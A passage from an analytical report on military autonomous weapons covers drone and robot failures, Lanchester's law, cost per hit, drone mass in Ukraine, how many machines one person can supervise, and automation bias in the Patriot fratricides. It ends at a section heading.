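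Reuters traced both accidents to a combination of software failures and human error, including communication breakdowns between the boats' own systems and the outside company's autonomy software. The Pentagon paused a contract with L3Harris, one of the software suppliers.

The *Wall Street Journal* later reported that more than a dozen boats running Anduril's Lattice software rejected their instructions and stopped during an exercise in May 2025. The boats' designers had chosen stopping as the safety response, which is sensible for a boat alone in open water but dangerous in a crowded formation, as the July collision showed. Anduril replied that failures of this kind are a normal part of development. That is a reasonable defence, because tests are meant to find faults and a programme that never reported any would be more worrying.

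### Uran-9 and the South African gun

Russia's Uran-9 is a tracked robot the size of a small armoured vehicle, with a 30 mm cannon and anti-tank missiles. Around May 2018, Russia disclosed that it had tried the robot in Syria. In June a Russian military researcher told a conference that the control link had held for only 300 to 500 metres among low buildings, although operators were supposed to control the robot from several kilometres away. Operators lost control 17 times for up to a minute and twice for up to an hour and a half.

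The cannon fired late six times and failed once, and parts of the running gear broke. The sensors could pick out targets at about two kilometres instead of the promised six, and the robot couldn't shoot accurately while moving. These findings are unusually credible because they came from a Russian military institute, which had no interest in embarrassing its own side. The manufacturer later said that it had corrected the defects.

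People often cite an accident in South Africa as an early case of a robot killing soldiers. On 12 October 2007, during an exercise at the Lohatlha training ground, a computerised anti-aircraft gun swung round and fired along a line of other guns, killing nine soldiers and injuring 14 others. Early press reports suggested a software fault, but the defence ministry's inquiry blamed a mechanical failure in which a small pin sheared. The accident therefore provides very little evidence about autonomous targeting.

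### Causes, and whether a demonstration would reveal them

| Cause | Examples | Would a demonstration have revealed it? |
|---|---|---|
| Lost link | Jammed attack drones, Uran-9, stranded ground robots | Only with jamming, obstacles and realistic distances |
| Navigation | The Russian drone that hit a wall in Zaporizhzhia | Perhaps, on a course with buildings |
| Recognition | Patriot batteries that shot down allied aircraft in 2003 | Only with friendly or civilian objects present |
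| Mechanics | Drones that won't take off, dud warheads, Uran-9's running gear, the South African gun | Some faults, given random samples, live warheads and long use |
| Software integration | Drone boats in 2025 | Yes, and Navy tests did reveal it |
| Human error | Pilots who hit trees, troops who jam their own drones | Rarely, because the organisers choose the crews |

Target recognition has the fewest confirmed failures, though this may only be because so few weapons choose their own targets. The V2U's attack on a Ukrainian market may be another such failure, but its cause is still uncertain.

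Many failures have both a technical and a human cause. Enemy jamming caused 31% of the Donbas team's sorties to fail, but Jajcay says that commanders sometimes insisted on flying when they were almost certain that jammers were operating. Better radios would have saved some of those drones, and commanders could have saved others at no cost by waiting. Enemy fire, which is not in the table, also destroys robots that are working perfectly.

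Some of the most common faults would be easy to find. If a quarter of drones can't take off, a buyer who tests 20 chosen at random from a delivery has a 99.7% chance of finding at least one that can't. Buyers miss this fault at sales demonstrations only because the crews set the dead drones aside before the guests arrive. Buyers would find duds just as quickly if they insisted on live warheads. Lost links take more effort to reproduce, but tests on any range with a few buildings and a longer course would have exposed the Uran-9's link problems.

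The South African gun is the hardest case because a part that has worked for years can shear on any given day, and no single demonstration can rule that out. Armies deal with this by inspecting and maintaining their weapons and keeping people out of the line of fire.

### Who counts, and what they leave out

Military Times' *Ukraine says more than 80% of enemy targets now destroyed by drones* (2026) reports 819,737 video-confirmed hits in 2025, including nearly 240,000 on personnel. Mykhailo Fedorov, then defence minister, called the figures real, verified battlefield data. They are probably a sound record of hits, since the video requirement makes hits hard to invent. But units earn points for each hit, which gives them a reason to film every success and to prefer easy targets.

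The number of launches is missing, but if 20% to 40% of drones hit their targets, 819,737 hits would have taken roughly two to four million launches. That is plausible for a country that claims to build drones by the million. The hit total also includes reusable bombers, which can hit several targets in one flight, so this estimate may be too high.

Critics' evidence is selective too, since leaked videos of colliding boats reach the newspapers but footage of uneventful patrols doesn't. Jajcay says he joined his team enthusiastic and left disillusioned, which may have influenced his advice to NATO, though he published the more favourable 43% alongside the lower figure. His statistics cover one team in one of the most heavily fought-over sectors of the front, and he doesn't give the number of sorties.

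The causes of failure are uncertain as well. When a pilot's goggles go blank, he can't always tell whether the enemy jammed the drone, another crew was using his frequency or the transmitter broke. Crews may blame jamming too often, because it is common and isn't their fault.

Ukraine's defence ministry could probably estimate drone hit rates much more accurately than anyone else, since it knows roughly how many drones it issues and how many targets they hit. It has good reason to keep those rates secret, because a breakdown by model and sector would show Russia where its jammers were working.

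## Whether large numbers win battles

A drone that misses more often than it hits can still be a good weapon if it is cheap and plentiful. Some officials and scholars go further and argue that very large numbers of cheap autonomous machines will decide future battles. Sceptics reply that armies have always learned to survive new weapons, and that someone still has to occupy the ground afterwards.

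### The argument for mass

Kathleen Hicks, then US deputy defense secretary, argued for large numbers when she announced Replicator in August 2023. She said that China's biggest advantage was mass, meaning more ships, missiles and people. Arms Control Association's *Pentagon Plans Mass Autonomous Weapons Deployment* quotes her promise to counter it "with mass of our own", using machines that are "small, smart, cheap, and many". About a week later, according to the U.S. Department of Defense's *Hicks Discusses Replicator Initiative* (2023), she said such machines could help a determined defender stop a larger aggressor. She also imagined so many spacecraft that an enemy could not eliminate or degrade them all.

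The academic version of the argument uses the term "precise mass" for weapons that are both accurate and numerous. In the Second World War, fewer than 20% of bombs fell within 1,000 feet of their targets, so air forces needed huge numbers of them. The United States later built guided weapons that rarely missed but cost so much that it could afford relatively few. Horowitz and Schwartz (2024), in *Stealth and Scale*, argue that cheap guidance now lets even poor countries field large numbers of accurate weapons. They expect cheap machines to complement expensive ones rather than replace them. Submarines and stealth aircraft can still survive because the enemy can't find them, and cheap drones can help by wearing down the enemy's defences first.

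The US Navy used up several years' supply of Tomahawk missiles in the war with Iran, which gave this argument a practical basis. In *The Navy Needs Precise Mass and Here Is How to Get There*, Horowitz (2026) argues that the Navy should buy cheaper missiles and robot warships. The hull of one test ship, the Defiant, cost about $25 million, while the first ship of an abandoned larger design with room for a crew would have cost $500 million. He concedes that the Navy has not yet shown that such ships work reliably under jamming and cyber attack.

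Horowitz also quotes Mike Benitez, who runs a defence company, defining affordable mass as "the ability to replace losses as fast as they are likely to occur." Mass in this sense is a rate of supply, not a stockpile. *Project Agincourt and the New US Autonomous Warfare Command* (Ryan, 2026) quotes Robert Brovdi, who commands Ukraine's drone forces, as saying in September 2026 that new drone technology sometimes appears before an army has finished buying the previous kind, which is a reason to prefer fast resupply to a large stockpile.

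The Pentagon's Project Agincourt team has made a more cautious promise. Its leaders, Owen West and Max Strasiser, wrote in October 2026 that the Pentagon would use competitions, exercises and combat performance to decide which systems to buy in quantity and which to cut, according to MeriTalk's *Pentagon Details New Acquisition Model for Autonomous Warfare*.

At the Brookings Institution event *Replicator and Beyond* (2025), David Berger, a former commandant of the US Marine Corps, raised a problem for Hicks's plan. He had decided years earlier that China would out-produce the United States. If numbers win battles and China can build more machines, a race to build them helps China. Berger still wanted robots, but mainly to let a small force cover a larger area. Hicks's best answer is that a defender doesn't need to match the attacker's drones. To stop an invasion of Taiwan, for example, the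 defenders would need enough drones to sink the transport ships, which are large, slow and hard to replace.

### Lanchester's square law

The British engineer Frederick Lanchester worked out a mathematical case for numbers in 1914. Suppose A machines fight B machines. Each machine on side A destroys enemies at a rate α, and each machine on side B does so at a rate β. The losses are then

dA/dt = −βB

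dB/dt = −αA

In Lanchester's model, each side loses machines at a rate proportional to the number of enemies shooting at it: dA/dt = −βB and dB/dt = −αA, where A and B are the numbers of machines on each side and α and β are their quality. Dividing one equation by the other gives αA dA = βB dB, and integrating shows that αA² − βB² stays constant. If both sides fight to the end, side A wins if αA² is larger than βB², and side B wins if it is smaller. Lanchester therefore measured a force's fighting strength as its quality multiplied by the square of its numbers.

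If 1,000 machines fight 500 equally good ones, the larger force destroys all 500 and loses about 134, leaving √(1,000² − 500²), or about 866. It starts with twice as many guns firing at half as many targets, and its advantage grows as the smaller force shrinks.

Under the square law, an army also does better if it sends its machines together. Against 800 equal opponents, 1,000 machines win with 600 left. If the 1,000 arrive in two waves of 500, the enemy destroys the first wave and has about 624 machines left, then destroys the second and has about 374.

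The law makes cheap robots look very attractive to buyers. If a robot costs a tenth as much, an army can buy ten times as many for the same money, which under the law multiplies the force's strength by 100. The cheap robots would then match the expensive ones even if each were only a hundredth as effective. Because the predicted advantage is so large, buyers have good reason to check the law's assumptions carefully.

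Lanchester assumed that every machine can fire at any enemy, switches to a new target as soon as it destroys one, and keeps the same hit rate throughout the battle. He also assumed that no machine hides, retreats or runs out of ammunition. In a narrow street, however, only the machines at the front can shoot. If both sides fire blindly into an area, a crowded force also gives the enemy more to hit. In these cases, strength is closer to αA, a relationship known as the linear law. Ten times as many robots are then ten times as strong, so a robot at a tenth of the price has to be at least a tenth as effective to give as much strength for the same money.

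These equations fit some real battles better than others. In 1954, J. H. Engel matched them closely to American losses on Iwo Jima, but he had no daily figures for the Japanese, which made a good fit easier. Later researchers had daily records from both sides at Kursk and in the Ardennes, and found that none of the simple versions fitted well. The law helps explain why numbers can matter so much, but it is poor at predicting who will win.

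### Robots that never arrive

Suppose an army sends 1,000 robots and only half arrive in working order. Since 500² is a quarter of 1,000², they have a quarter of the intended strength. If all 1,000 arrive but destroy targets half as fast as they should, α falls by half and so does their strength. In Lanchester's model, breaking down on the way is therefore worse than shooting badly, because a robot that arrives with a jammed gun still draws enemy fire away from the others.

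The army could send 2,000 robots to get 1,000 working ones, which doubles the cost. That may still be worthwhile for a cheap machine, but the army has to know before the battle what share will arrive working. If it plans for 1,000 and gets 500, it can lose to a force it expected to beat comfortably.

Software matters too, because the square law assumes that all the machines can fight at once. Aditi Kumar, who helped run Replicator, said at the Brookings Institution event that thousands of pieces of hardware were not much help to a commander who had to coordinate them. Her team therefore spent a good deal of its money on data and control software.

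### Cost per hit

Lanchester's equations suit robots that keep shooting until something destroys them. A one-way attack drone gets a single attempt, so it is closer to ammunition, and a simpler measure works better:

cost per hit = unit cost ÷ hit probability

A $5,000 drone that hits its target 20% of the time costs $25,000 per hit. Suppose guidance software raises the drone's price by 15%. Whether the army should buy the upgraded drone depends on the conditions, as these invented cases show.

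| Drone | Price | Chance of a hit | Cost per hit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basic | $5,000 | 20% | $25,000 |
| With guidance that doubles the hit rate | $5,750 | 40% | $14,375 |
| With guidance that makes no difference | $5,750 | 20% | $28,750 |
| Basic, with easy targets and no jamming | $5,000 | 80% | $6,250 |
| With guidance that never misses, same conditions | $5,750 | 100% | $5,750 |

Guidance pays for itself once it raises the hit rate by more than 15%, in this case from 20% to above 23%. Where the basic drone already hits 80% of the time, even perfect software cuts the cost per hit by only 8%. A maker can therefore best show the value of guidance software by demonstrating it under heavy jamming, which is also where soldiers need it.

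Horowitz and Schwartz apply the same reasoning to the Shahed, the Iranian long-range drone that Russia fires at Ukrainian cities. They argue that a success rate of 10% or 20% is financially sustainable. The drone's American copy costs about $35,000. At that price, each hit would cost $350,000 at a 10% success rate and $175,000 at 20%. An American air-launched cruise missile can cost $2 million, so it would cost more per hit even if it never missed. But its warhead is several times heavier and could destroy some buildings that would survive a Shahed.

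Cost per hit also leaves out time. If ten armoured vehicles drive at a trench and each drone has a 20% chance of hitting one, the defenders need about 50 launches to hit them all. A platoon that can launch only 20 before the vehicles arrive will hit about four. It would do better with 20 drones at $15,000 that hit half the time, even though each hit would cost $30,000 instead of $25,000.

### One fault in every drone

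Hicks's hope that an enemy could never degrade all of her machines depends on avoiding common-mode failures, in which one shared fault disables them all at once.

Suppose 1,000 drones each have a 10% chance of failing, and the failures are independent. About 100 will fail, and the number will almost always be between 70 and 130. A commander who needs 800 working drones can count on having them. Now suppose instead that the only fault is one all the drones share, and that it disables them all in one attack in ten. The average loss is still 100 drones per attack, but 90% of attacks lose none and 10% lose all 1,000. Buying another 1,000 of the same model doesn't help, because they would fail in the same attacks.

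Shared faults are easy to miss in a trial. If a fault appears on one day in ten and the whole trial takes place on a single day, the testers have a 90% chance of missing it, whether they fly ten drones or 1,000. They would learn more by flying ten drones a day on 100 days.

Buying different designs protects an army only if it can do the job with part of its force. Suppose an army splits 1,000 drones evenly between two models, each with an independent 10% chance of a fault that disables every drone of that model. Both models fail together only 1% of the time, so a commander who needs 500 drones succeeds 99% of the time, up from 90% with a single model. But a commander who needs 800 succeeds only 81% of the time (0.9 × 0.9), because both models have to work.

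Two different drones can also depend on the same outside service. On 24 July 2025, a software failure shut down the Starlink satellite network for about two and a half hours. Many Ukrainian units use Starlink to share video from their drones, and Brovdi reported that it was down along the entire front. This outage was accidental, but an enemy who discovers how to cause one will save it for the day of an attack, so "one time in ten" is too low an estimate for any fault that somebody can trigger.

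### Why sceptics doubt a revolution

The most careful sceptical study, *Why Drones Have Not Revolutionized War* (2022), came out just as the full-scale war in Ukraine was starting. Calcara, Gilli and colleagues examined three popular claims: that drones slip through air defences and so favour the attacker, that they let weak armies match strong ones, and that they make close combat unnecessary. They rejected all three after comparing them with the wars in Libya, Syria and Nagorno-Karabakh, where journalists and experts had credited drones with extraordinary effects.

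Their explanation is a contest between hiding and finding that began when good anti-aircraft missiles appeared in the 1960s. Since then, an aircraft visible to the enemy is likely to be shot down, so pilots fly low, jam radars and release decoys. Defenders have to hide too, because a radar gives away its position whenever it transmits. Neither missiles nor drones gave one side a lasting advantage. In the 1973 war, Israel lost about 50 aircraft in three days to Arab air defences. Nine years later, it destroyed Syria's missile batteries in Lebanon, partly by using decoy drones, and lost hardly any aircraft.

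In recent wars, skilled and well-equipped forces used drones successfully against much weaker opponents. According to the summary of the evidence in Defence Industry Europe's *Drone warfare*, drones became less effective when the enemy brought in advanced air defences, and they did not enable any force to win a war without troops on the ground.

Stephen Biddle, a political scientist at Columbia University, makes a similar argument about land warfare. Since the First World War, good armies have survived heavy fire by spreading out, using cover and moving in small groups while other weapons force the enemy to take cover. In *Why new tech hasn't revolutionized warfare in Ukraine* (2023), he calls the changes there evolutionary and says they offer a weaker case for transforming the US military than many people assume. According to a summary by Columbia's Saltzman Institute of War and Peace Studies,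 he reasons that how armies use a technology often matters more than the technology itself, and that both sides had already adapted enough to remove much of the effect of new equipment.

Tanks were already suffering heavy losses in 1918, although people often cite such losses as proof of a revolution in warfare. Britain began the battle of Amiens that August with more than 400 tanks, and after five days of losses and breakdowns it had about six fit to fight. Armies kept buying tanks for another century despite these losses.

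Both arguments apply less well today, however. Calcara and colleagues studied only drones of more than 600 kg, which fly back to base and are too expensive to throw away. A first-person-view drone can follow a soldier through a doorway, and if it misses, the attacker can send another. Biddle was writing in August 2023, before either side had nearly as many of these drones as it does now.

### Casualty shares in Ukraine

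Advocates of large numbers usually start with casualty figures, such as the estimate that drones cause about 70% of Russian casualties. RUSI reported in February 2025 that small drones accounted for 60% to 70% of damaged and destroyed Russian equipment. Both figures are very high for weapons that hardly existed in this form before 2022.

A weapon's share of casualties can rise without the weapon getting any better, though. Suppose an army causes 1,000 casualties a month, 700 with artillery and 300 with drones. If it runs short of shells and artillery casualties fall to 130, the drones' share rises from 30% to 70% while the enemy's total losses fall by more than half. Ukraine did run short of shells in early 2024, and the shortage probably explains part of the rise in the drones' share. It can't explain all of it, because the number of drone hits Ukraine confirms on video has also grown enormously.

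It can also be hard to tell how much each weapon contributed. If a mine stops a vehicle and a drone then destroys it, the drone may get the credit because its crew has the video. Most sorties by Jajcay's Donbas team were second strikes of this kind. But artillery crews now rely on drones to find targets and correct their aim, so a casualty from a shell may depend heavily on a drone that never attacked. The shares are good evidence that drones have become the main killing weapon on this front, but they don't show whether a commander with a limited budget should buy drones instead of shells.

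### Cheap drones against cheap drones

Russia's long-range attacks are the closest thing to an experiment with large numbers. On the night of 6 September 2025, it launched 13 missiles and 810 drones, then a record. Ukraine's air force said it had shot down or jammed 747 of the drones, and more than 50 hit something, including the main government building in Kyiv. The success rate was roughly 7%, below the 10% that Horowitz and Schwartz considered affordable. At $35,000 per drone, each hit would have cost more than $500,000, but the true figure is lower because many of the drones were cheap decoys, which Russia sends to make the defenders waste ammunition.

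Russia kept up such attacks, so it evidently thought them worth the money. They severely damaged Ukraine's power supply but did not make its government give in.

The economic argument was stronger on the cost of defense. A Patriot missile costs about $4 million, and an army that fires them at $35,000 drones will run out of missiles first. Ukraine responded with interceptor drones, which are small, fast aircraft that ram the attacker or explode beside it. General Oleksandr Syrskyi, Ukraine's commander-in-chief, said they flew about 6,300 missions in February 2026 and destroyed more than 1,500 Russian drones. That is a success rate of about 24%, so at a typical price of $3,000 per interceptor, destroying a drone costs about $12,600. Some interceptors return unused, which lowers the cost further.

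The figure makes the interceptors look slightly better than they are, because the 1,500 included reconnaissance drones and other types as well as Shaheds. Even so, the defender can now spend less than the attacker on each drone, which was hardly possible when Hicks gave her speech. Russia has started fitting some Shaheds with jet engines, which make them too fast for many interceptors but also more expensive. This contest resembles the one Calcara and colleagues described, except that their defenders needed advanced radars and missiles, while Ukraine's can do part of the job with large numbers of cheap interceptors.

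Ukraine's best-known drone success used only 117 small drones, hidden in lorries and launched beside Russian air bases on 1 June 2025. Ukraine claimed to have hit 41 aircraft, and satellite images confirmed that about a dozen had been destroyed, including bombers that Russia no longer builds. The operation supports Horowitz's point that cheap, precise weapons can destroy very expensive ones, but it took about 18 months to prepare and relied on surprise. Sending 117 drones across the front line in the usual way would have achieved very little.

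### Taking and holding ground

In 2025, with both sides flying drones in unprecedented numbers, Russia captured less than 1% of Ukraine's territory. This fits Biddle's comparison with earlier wars of attrition. Drones have mostly helped the defender, which fits Calcara and colleagues' doubt that they favour the attacker. But it also partly supports Hicks, who proposed mass as a way for a defender to stop a larger aggressor.

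Minefields and artillery also stop attacks, so drones may not be the only cause of the slow front. Some officers blame the armies themselves. Salinas and LeVay (2026), in *Is the Age of Drones Really the Age of Poor Maneuver?*, accept that drones are lethal and shape how troops move, but their title raises the possibility that a better-trained army could still break through. Nobody has tested this, because no army with a strong air force and well-practised ground troops has attacked a defence full of small drones.

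Soldiers have adapted much as Biddle would expect, by living underground, spreading nets over roads and moving on foot in twos and threes. Even so, trucks can't get near the front, and a commander who gathers a column of tanks will probably lose it before it reaches the enemy. Drones haven't transformed war in the sense of letting one side win quickly, but they have changed how soldiers move, eat and die, and "evolutionary" is too mild a word for that change.

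The fighting around Pokrovsk, a city in eastern Ukraine, showed the weakness of relying on drones. Ukraine was short of infantry and used drones to cover the gaps between its positions. In August 2025, small groups of Russian soldiers walked through those gaps north of the city and got more than 10 km behind the line, and Ukraine had to send infantry to push them back. In November, thick fog over Pokrovsk made drone pilots on that part of the front lose sight of the roads at the same time, and Russian troops drove into the city on motorcycles and in battered cars.

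## How many machines a person can supervise

Drones that stand in for infantry, as they did at Pokrovsk, still need people. CSIS counts at least three people per first-person-view drone attack, so an army attacking with 1,000 drones at once would need at least 3,000 people. Plans for very large numbers of robots therefore depend on fan-out, the number of machines one person can supervise effectively.

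### What a supervisor has to do

Suppose a lieutenant is supervising several drones that choose their own targets along a road. She has to know where the drones are, where her own troops are and what has changed since she last looked. When a drone proposes an attack, she has to judge whether the object is a tank, whether it belongs to the enemy and who is near it.

She also has to act in time. A drone flying at 100 km/h covers its last 500 metres in 18 seconds. If she takes five seconds to notice the dive, eight to decide and one to send the order, she can stop the attack with four seconds to spare. If two drones dive at once, she finishes deciding about the second after 21 seconds, when it has already struck.

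Finally, a supervisor needs to know whether her order arrived. Suppose the radio link carries 90% of messages in each direction. If she orders a drone to break off an attack, its confirmation reaches her 81% of the time. The other 19% of the time she hears nothing, either because the order was lost (10%) or because the drone received it but the confirmation was lost (9%). So when she hears nothing, there is about a 53% chance that the attack is still going ahead.

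### The fan-out formula

A simple formula gives a first estimate of how many machines one person can handle:

fan-out = (time a machine runs unattended ÷ attention time it needs) + 1

One person can supervise 10 machines if each runs by itself for 180 seconds and then needs 20 seconds of attention. After helping one machine, she has 180 seconds before it needs her again, which is enough time to help the other nine.

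The idea of fan-out, the number of robots one person can operate at once, comes from Olsen and Wood (2004). *Fan-out* calculates it by dividing the time a robot makes useful progress after a command by the time its user spends on it. If a robot needs 20 seconds of attention in every 200 and keeps working during those 20 seconds, its fan-out is 200 ÷ 20, or 10. If it stops while the user attends to it, only nine of the ten robots are working at any moment. Their example of a low fan-out is a car, which needs its driver almost all the time, so nobody can drive two at once.

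These invented cases show how much the answer varies:

| Machine | Runs unattended | Needs attention | Fan-out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attack drone with last-mile autonomy | 18 seconds | 10 minutes | 1.03 |
| Supply robot that often gets stuck | 5 minutes | 1 minute | 6 |
| The example above | 3 minutes | 20 seconds | 10 |
| Patrol drone that rarely needs help | 33 minutes | 20 seconds | 100 |

Last-mile autonomy may help a pilot hit more targets, but it barely reduces the number of pilots an army needs, because someone still has to fly each drone to its target.

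### Why the real number is usually lower

The formula treats attention time as fixed, but attention time tends to grow with the number of robots. Olsen and Wood divide it into four parts: checking all the robots to see which needs help, remembering what that robot was doing, working out a solution and entering the command. The first two take longer with more robots. If each additional robot adds one second to every visit, fan-out in the example falls from 10 to 7.

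Unattended time is also easy to overestimate. Olsen and Wood first measured it by giving a simulated robot a random goal and timing how long it ran before it arrived or got stuck. The results were much too high because users redirected robots they saw heading for dead ends, and often gave them shorter tasks because they didn't trust them with long ones. A manufacturer that demonstrates its robot running alone for an hour may be making the same mistake, since a soldier who doesn't trust the robot will check on it every few minutes.

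Several machines may need help at once, leaving some waiting for the operator. Cummings and Mitchell (2008), in *Predicting Controller Capacity in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs*, argue that any estimate of how many machines a person can supervise has to include this waiting time, because the delays could cause the whole system to fail. The effect depends on the job. In simulations of robots surveying an area, *Scheduling for Humans and Team Size Issues in Multirobot Supervisory Control* found that the largest workable team was always at least as big as fan-out predicts. Waiting delays a survey robot's work, but it may cause an armed drone to lose its target or hit the wrong one.

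In battle, the number of machines a person supervises can also change without warning. In *Effects of Swarm Size Variability on Operator Workload*, Hunt, Landowska and colleagues (2026) showed 34 people seven-second clips of 4 to 24 simulated drones and asked which colour of drone had vanished. People became less accurate when the number rose by eight or more between clips. After it fell by two, they still tended to find the task harder than people who had been watching the smaller number all along, so a supervisor who has just lost two drones may not find the work easier right away. The volunteers were not soldiers, and spotting a missing dot is much simpler than judging an attack, so the study is little help in estimating how many armed drones a person could handle. Hunt and colleagues consider a universal number impractical.

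### A hundred machines asking for approval

Approving attacks can take more people than steering the machines. If 100 machines each request permission to attack once every ten minutes, a request arrives every six seconds on average. If a person takes 20 seconds to review each one, the army needs at least four people to keep up.

Four would be a poor choice, though, because requests sometimes arrive together. The delays below come from the standard formula for call-centre queues, assuming that requests arrive at random and that the time needed for each varies around an average of 20 seconds.

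| Supervisors | Share of time busy | Average wait | Requests that wait over 20 seconds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 83% | 20 seconds | 34% |
| 5 | 67% | 4 seconds | 6% |
| 6 | 56% | 1 second | 1% |

With six supervisors, almost every request gets a prompt answer, but each supervisor is idle nearly half the time. A manager trying to save money would probably cut two of them, which would make a third of the requests late.

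The formula underestimates how many people an attack requires because the machines reach the enemy together. If all 100 find a target in the same minute, six people taking 20 seconds per target would need more than five minutes to judge every target. Judging them all within a minute would take 34 people. Twenty seconds may also be far too short for a difficult case, such as a van that could belong to soldiers or a family.

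### One commander and a hundred robots

The best field measurements come from OFFSET, a programme run by the Pentagon's research agency, DARPA. *Can A Single Human Supervise A Swarm of 100 Heterogeneous Robots?* (Adams, Hamell and Walker, 2023) answers its title question with "Yes!" Julie Adams, a roboticist at Oregon State University, measured the workload of two commanders during the programme's final exercise, in November 2021, at a mock town on Fort Campbell, an army base.

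The commander wore a virtual-reality headset that showed a model of the town with the robots moving through it. The commander started a plan the team had written beforehand, or chose a tactic such as surveying a building, and software picked suitable robots and planned their routes. Nobody drove the robots individually. Drones with low batteries could request replacements automatically. In Oregon State University's *How many robots can a single human supervise?*, Adams compares the commander to a quarterback calling plays.

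One commander could manage so many OFFSET robots by supervising a few groups and stepping in when individual robots had trouble. If the commander had given each of 100 robots 20 seconds of attention in turn, each would have had to run unattended for 33 minutes, but the drones' batteries lasted only 10 to 20 minutes.

Sensors recorded the commanders' heart rate, breathing, posture and speech, and software used the readings to estimate their workload every five seconds. About 3% of the estimates (377 of 12,181) counted as overload. The longest continuous period of overload lasted three minutes and 35 seconds. Both commanders told Adams that they had never felt unable to continue.

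The hardest shift was a demonstration for distinguished visitors on 16 November, when the team planned to launch all 91 real robots at once and keep as many moving as possible. During the 35-minute visit, 16% of the estimates showed overload, compared with about 5% afterwards. Understanding what had happened to the swarm was at least as demanding as giving it orders. The highest estimate came when the commander was trying to work out which robots were still blocked near the launch area and whether returning ones had finished their tasks or been knocked out. The longest overload came after the visitors had left, during another attempt to find out which robots still worked.

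The 3% figure is only a rough guide to what soldiers would experience. Both commanders had helped develop the system since 2017 and used it for several hours a week. An eye tracker wouldn't fit with the headset, so Adams and colleagues estimated the visual workload, which one commander considered the heaviest part, from a model of a different task. Their noise meter also failed repeatedly, and they filled the gaps with random values in a realistic range.

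The claim that one person can command 100 robots also needs some qualification. On the main days the swarm had roughly 80 to 90 real robots, plus 30 to 125 simulated ones. Keeping it running took many other people, who watched for safety hazards, changed batteries and walked through the launch area to revive drones that the mock enemy had knocked out. *From Warfighting Needs to Robot Actuation* (2023) describes how another OFFSET team divided its human work into five roles, including a "swarm health engineer" who watched the communications network and the condition of individual robots.

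The commander also didn't have to judge whether a target was a soldier or a civilian. Printed tags stood for enemies, civilians and bombs. The robots read the tags with their cameras, and the software looked up what each one meant. OFFSET is good evidence that a trained person can direct a large swarm through a town, but it doesn't show that the same person could judge 100 proposed attacks.

Radio trouble caused a different kind of failure. On 17 November, the team's mobile network kept breaking down for the first hour and a half of a shift, and the team had to restart every robot after each breakdown. Even a commander with attention to spare could not direct robots that received no orders.

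### China's 200 drones

Chinese television made an unverified claim that one soldier controlled more than 200 drones. Rediff's *One operator, 200 drones* (2026) reports that the National University of Defence Technology, which belongs to the Chinese military, ran the test. The reports give no workload measurements or list of failures, so the claim is harder to assess than OFFSET's results. OFFSET's largest swarm also had 200 robots, but 60 of them were simulated and two commanders shared control.

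The figure of 200 drones per soldier is believable. Entertainment companies fly thousands of drones in light shows from a single computer, because each drone follows a preprogrammed route. Keeping 200 drones together while the enemy jams them is much harder, and choosing targets for them is harder still. If the soldier spent 20 seconds approving each drone's attack, approving all 200 would take more than an hour. In a real battle, the soldier would therefore have to approve attacks in groups or leave the decisions to software.

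*China's Civil-Military Drone Fusion* (Foreign Policy Research Institute, 2026) quotes engineers at CETC, a Chinese state-owned electronics company, as saying that a group of 96 drones can finish the mission together "even with zero signal". If that is true, their operator supervises the 96 drones only while the link works.

### Does approval involve judgment?

A busy supervisor can always keep up by approving everything. She may not realise she is doing this, because people tend to accept a computer's answer over their own evidence, which psychologists call automation bias.

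Colin Holbrook and colleagues tested how a robot's advice affects simulated decisions to kill, in two experiments published in *Scientific Reports* in 2024. Participants briefly saw images marked as enemies or allies, then saw one of them again without the mark and had to decide whether to fire a missile. A robot then agreed or disagreed, and participants could change their decision. The robot's advice was random, but in the larger experiment people reversed their decision roughly two-thirds of the time when it disagreed. Their accuracy fell from about 70% to about 50%. The researchers had shown them pictures of civilian victims beforehand and asked them to take the task seriously.

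The participants were not trained soldiers, and the images disappeared so fast that many must have been unsure of their first answer. Someone who is unsure and believes the adviser is competent can reasonably defer to the advice. But a supervisor with a blurred video and 20 seconds to decide will often be unsure too.

Experience with AI seems to affect how much people trust it, though more experience doesn't always help. Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, gave 9,000 adults in nine countries an identification task with advice from a human or an AI. People with the least experience of AI were slightly inclined to distrust it. Those with a little knowledge showed automation bias, which levelled off among those who knew the most. A short course on a new weapon could therefore leave soldiers trusting its software more than they should. The study surveyed the general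 public, however, so an army would need to check the effect on its own operators.

Trained specialists may do better. In a 2025 experiment by Emely Rosbach and colleagues, 28 pathology experts estimated the share of tumour cells in images, first alone and then with AI advice. The advice improved their overall performance, but in 7% of cases they abandoned a correct estimate after receiving wrong advice. Time pressure didn't make these reversals more common, but it seemed to make the resulting errors larger.

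People can also trust software too little. In an online fact-checking experiment, Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky (2026) found that participants put in less effort when the AI was confident, yet gave its predictions too little weight, mainly because they overrated their own judgement. Drone supervisors could make the same mistakes, barely checking proposals made with high confidence and overruling good ones because they trust their own judgement more.

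Suppose software proposes 1,000 attacks and 50 of them are wrong. A supervisor who examines every proposal and spots 80% of the wrong ones will stop 40. If she properly examines only one in five and approves the rest, she will stop about eight. The army will record 1,000 human decisions in both cases. To tell the difference, testers can include known wrong targets in an exercise and count how many she approves. Airport security services already do something similar by adding images of weapons to X-rays of luggage.

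### The Patriot cases

American Patriot batteries shot down two allied aircraft during the 2003 invasion of Iraq. The Patriot is a ground-based missile system whose software identifies incoming aircraft and missiles and can fire automatically. On 23 March, one battery's software classified a British Tornado jet as an anti-radar missile. The crew had very little time to decide, accepted the classification and fired, killing both airmen. The British inquiry found that the software's criteria for such missiles were too broad, that the aircraft's identification signal had probably failed and that the battery lacked its full communications equipment.

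On 2 April, a Patriot killed the pilot of a US Navy F/A-18 after the software falsely detected an incoming ballistic missile. According to Paul Scharre, an officer ordered the launchers made ready without realising that the system was in automatic mode and would then fire by itself. People were supervising in both cases, but the first crew trusted a wrong label and the supervisor in the second case misunderstood what an order would do.

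The US Defense Science Board, a panel that advises the Pentagon, later concluded that the Patriot system had operated largely automatically and that the Army had trained operators to trust its software. The board recommended giving operators more control. It also noted that allied aircraft flew about 41,000 missions in an area with up to 60 Patriot units, so even a tiny error rate could produce a few deaths. By the Army's count, Patriots shot down nine Iraqi missiles in the same war, so two of the 11 targets they destroyed, or 18%, were friendly.

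These cases are poor evidence about large swarms, since each crew handled only a few objects on a screen. They show how people can fail to stop a wrong attack even when each person supervises few machines. The crews had little time to decide because ballistic missiles are fast, and a supervisor of slow ground robots could often take longer to check a target.

### Approving groups, areas and periods

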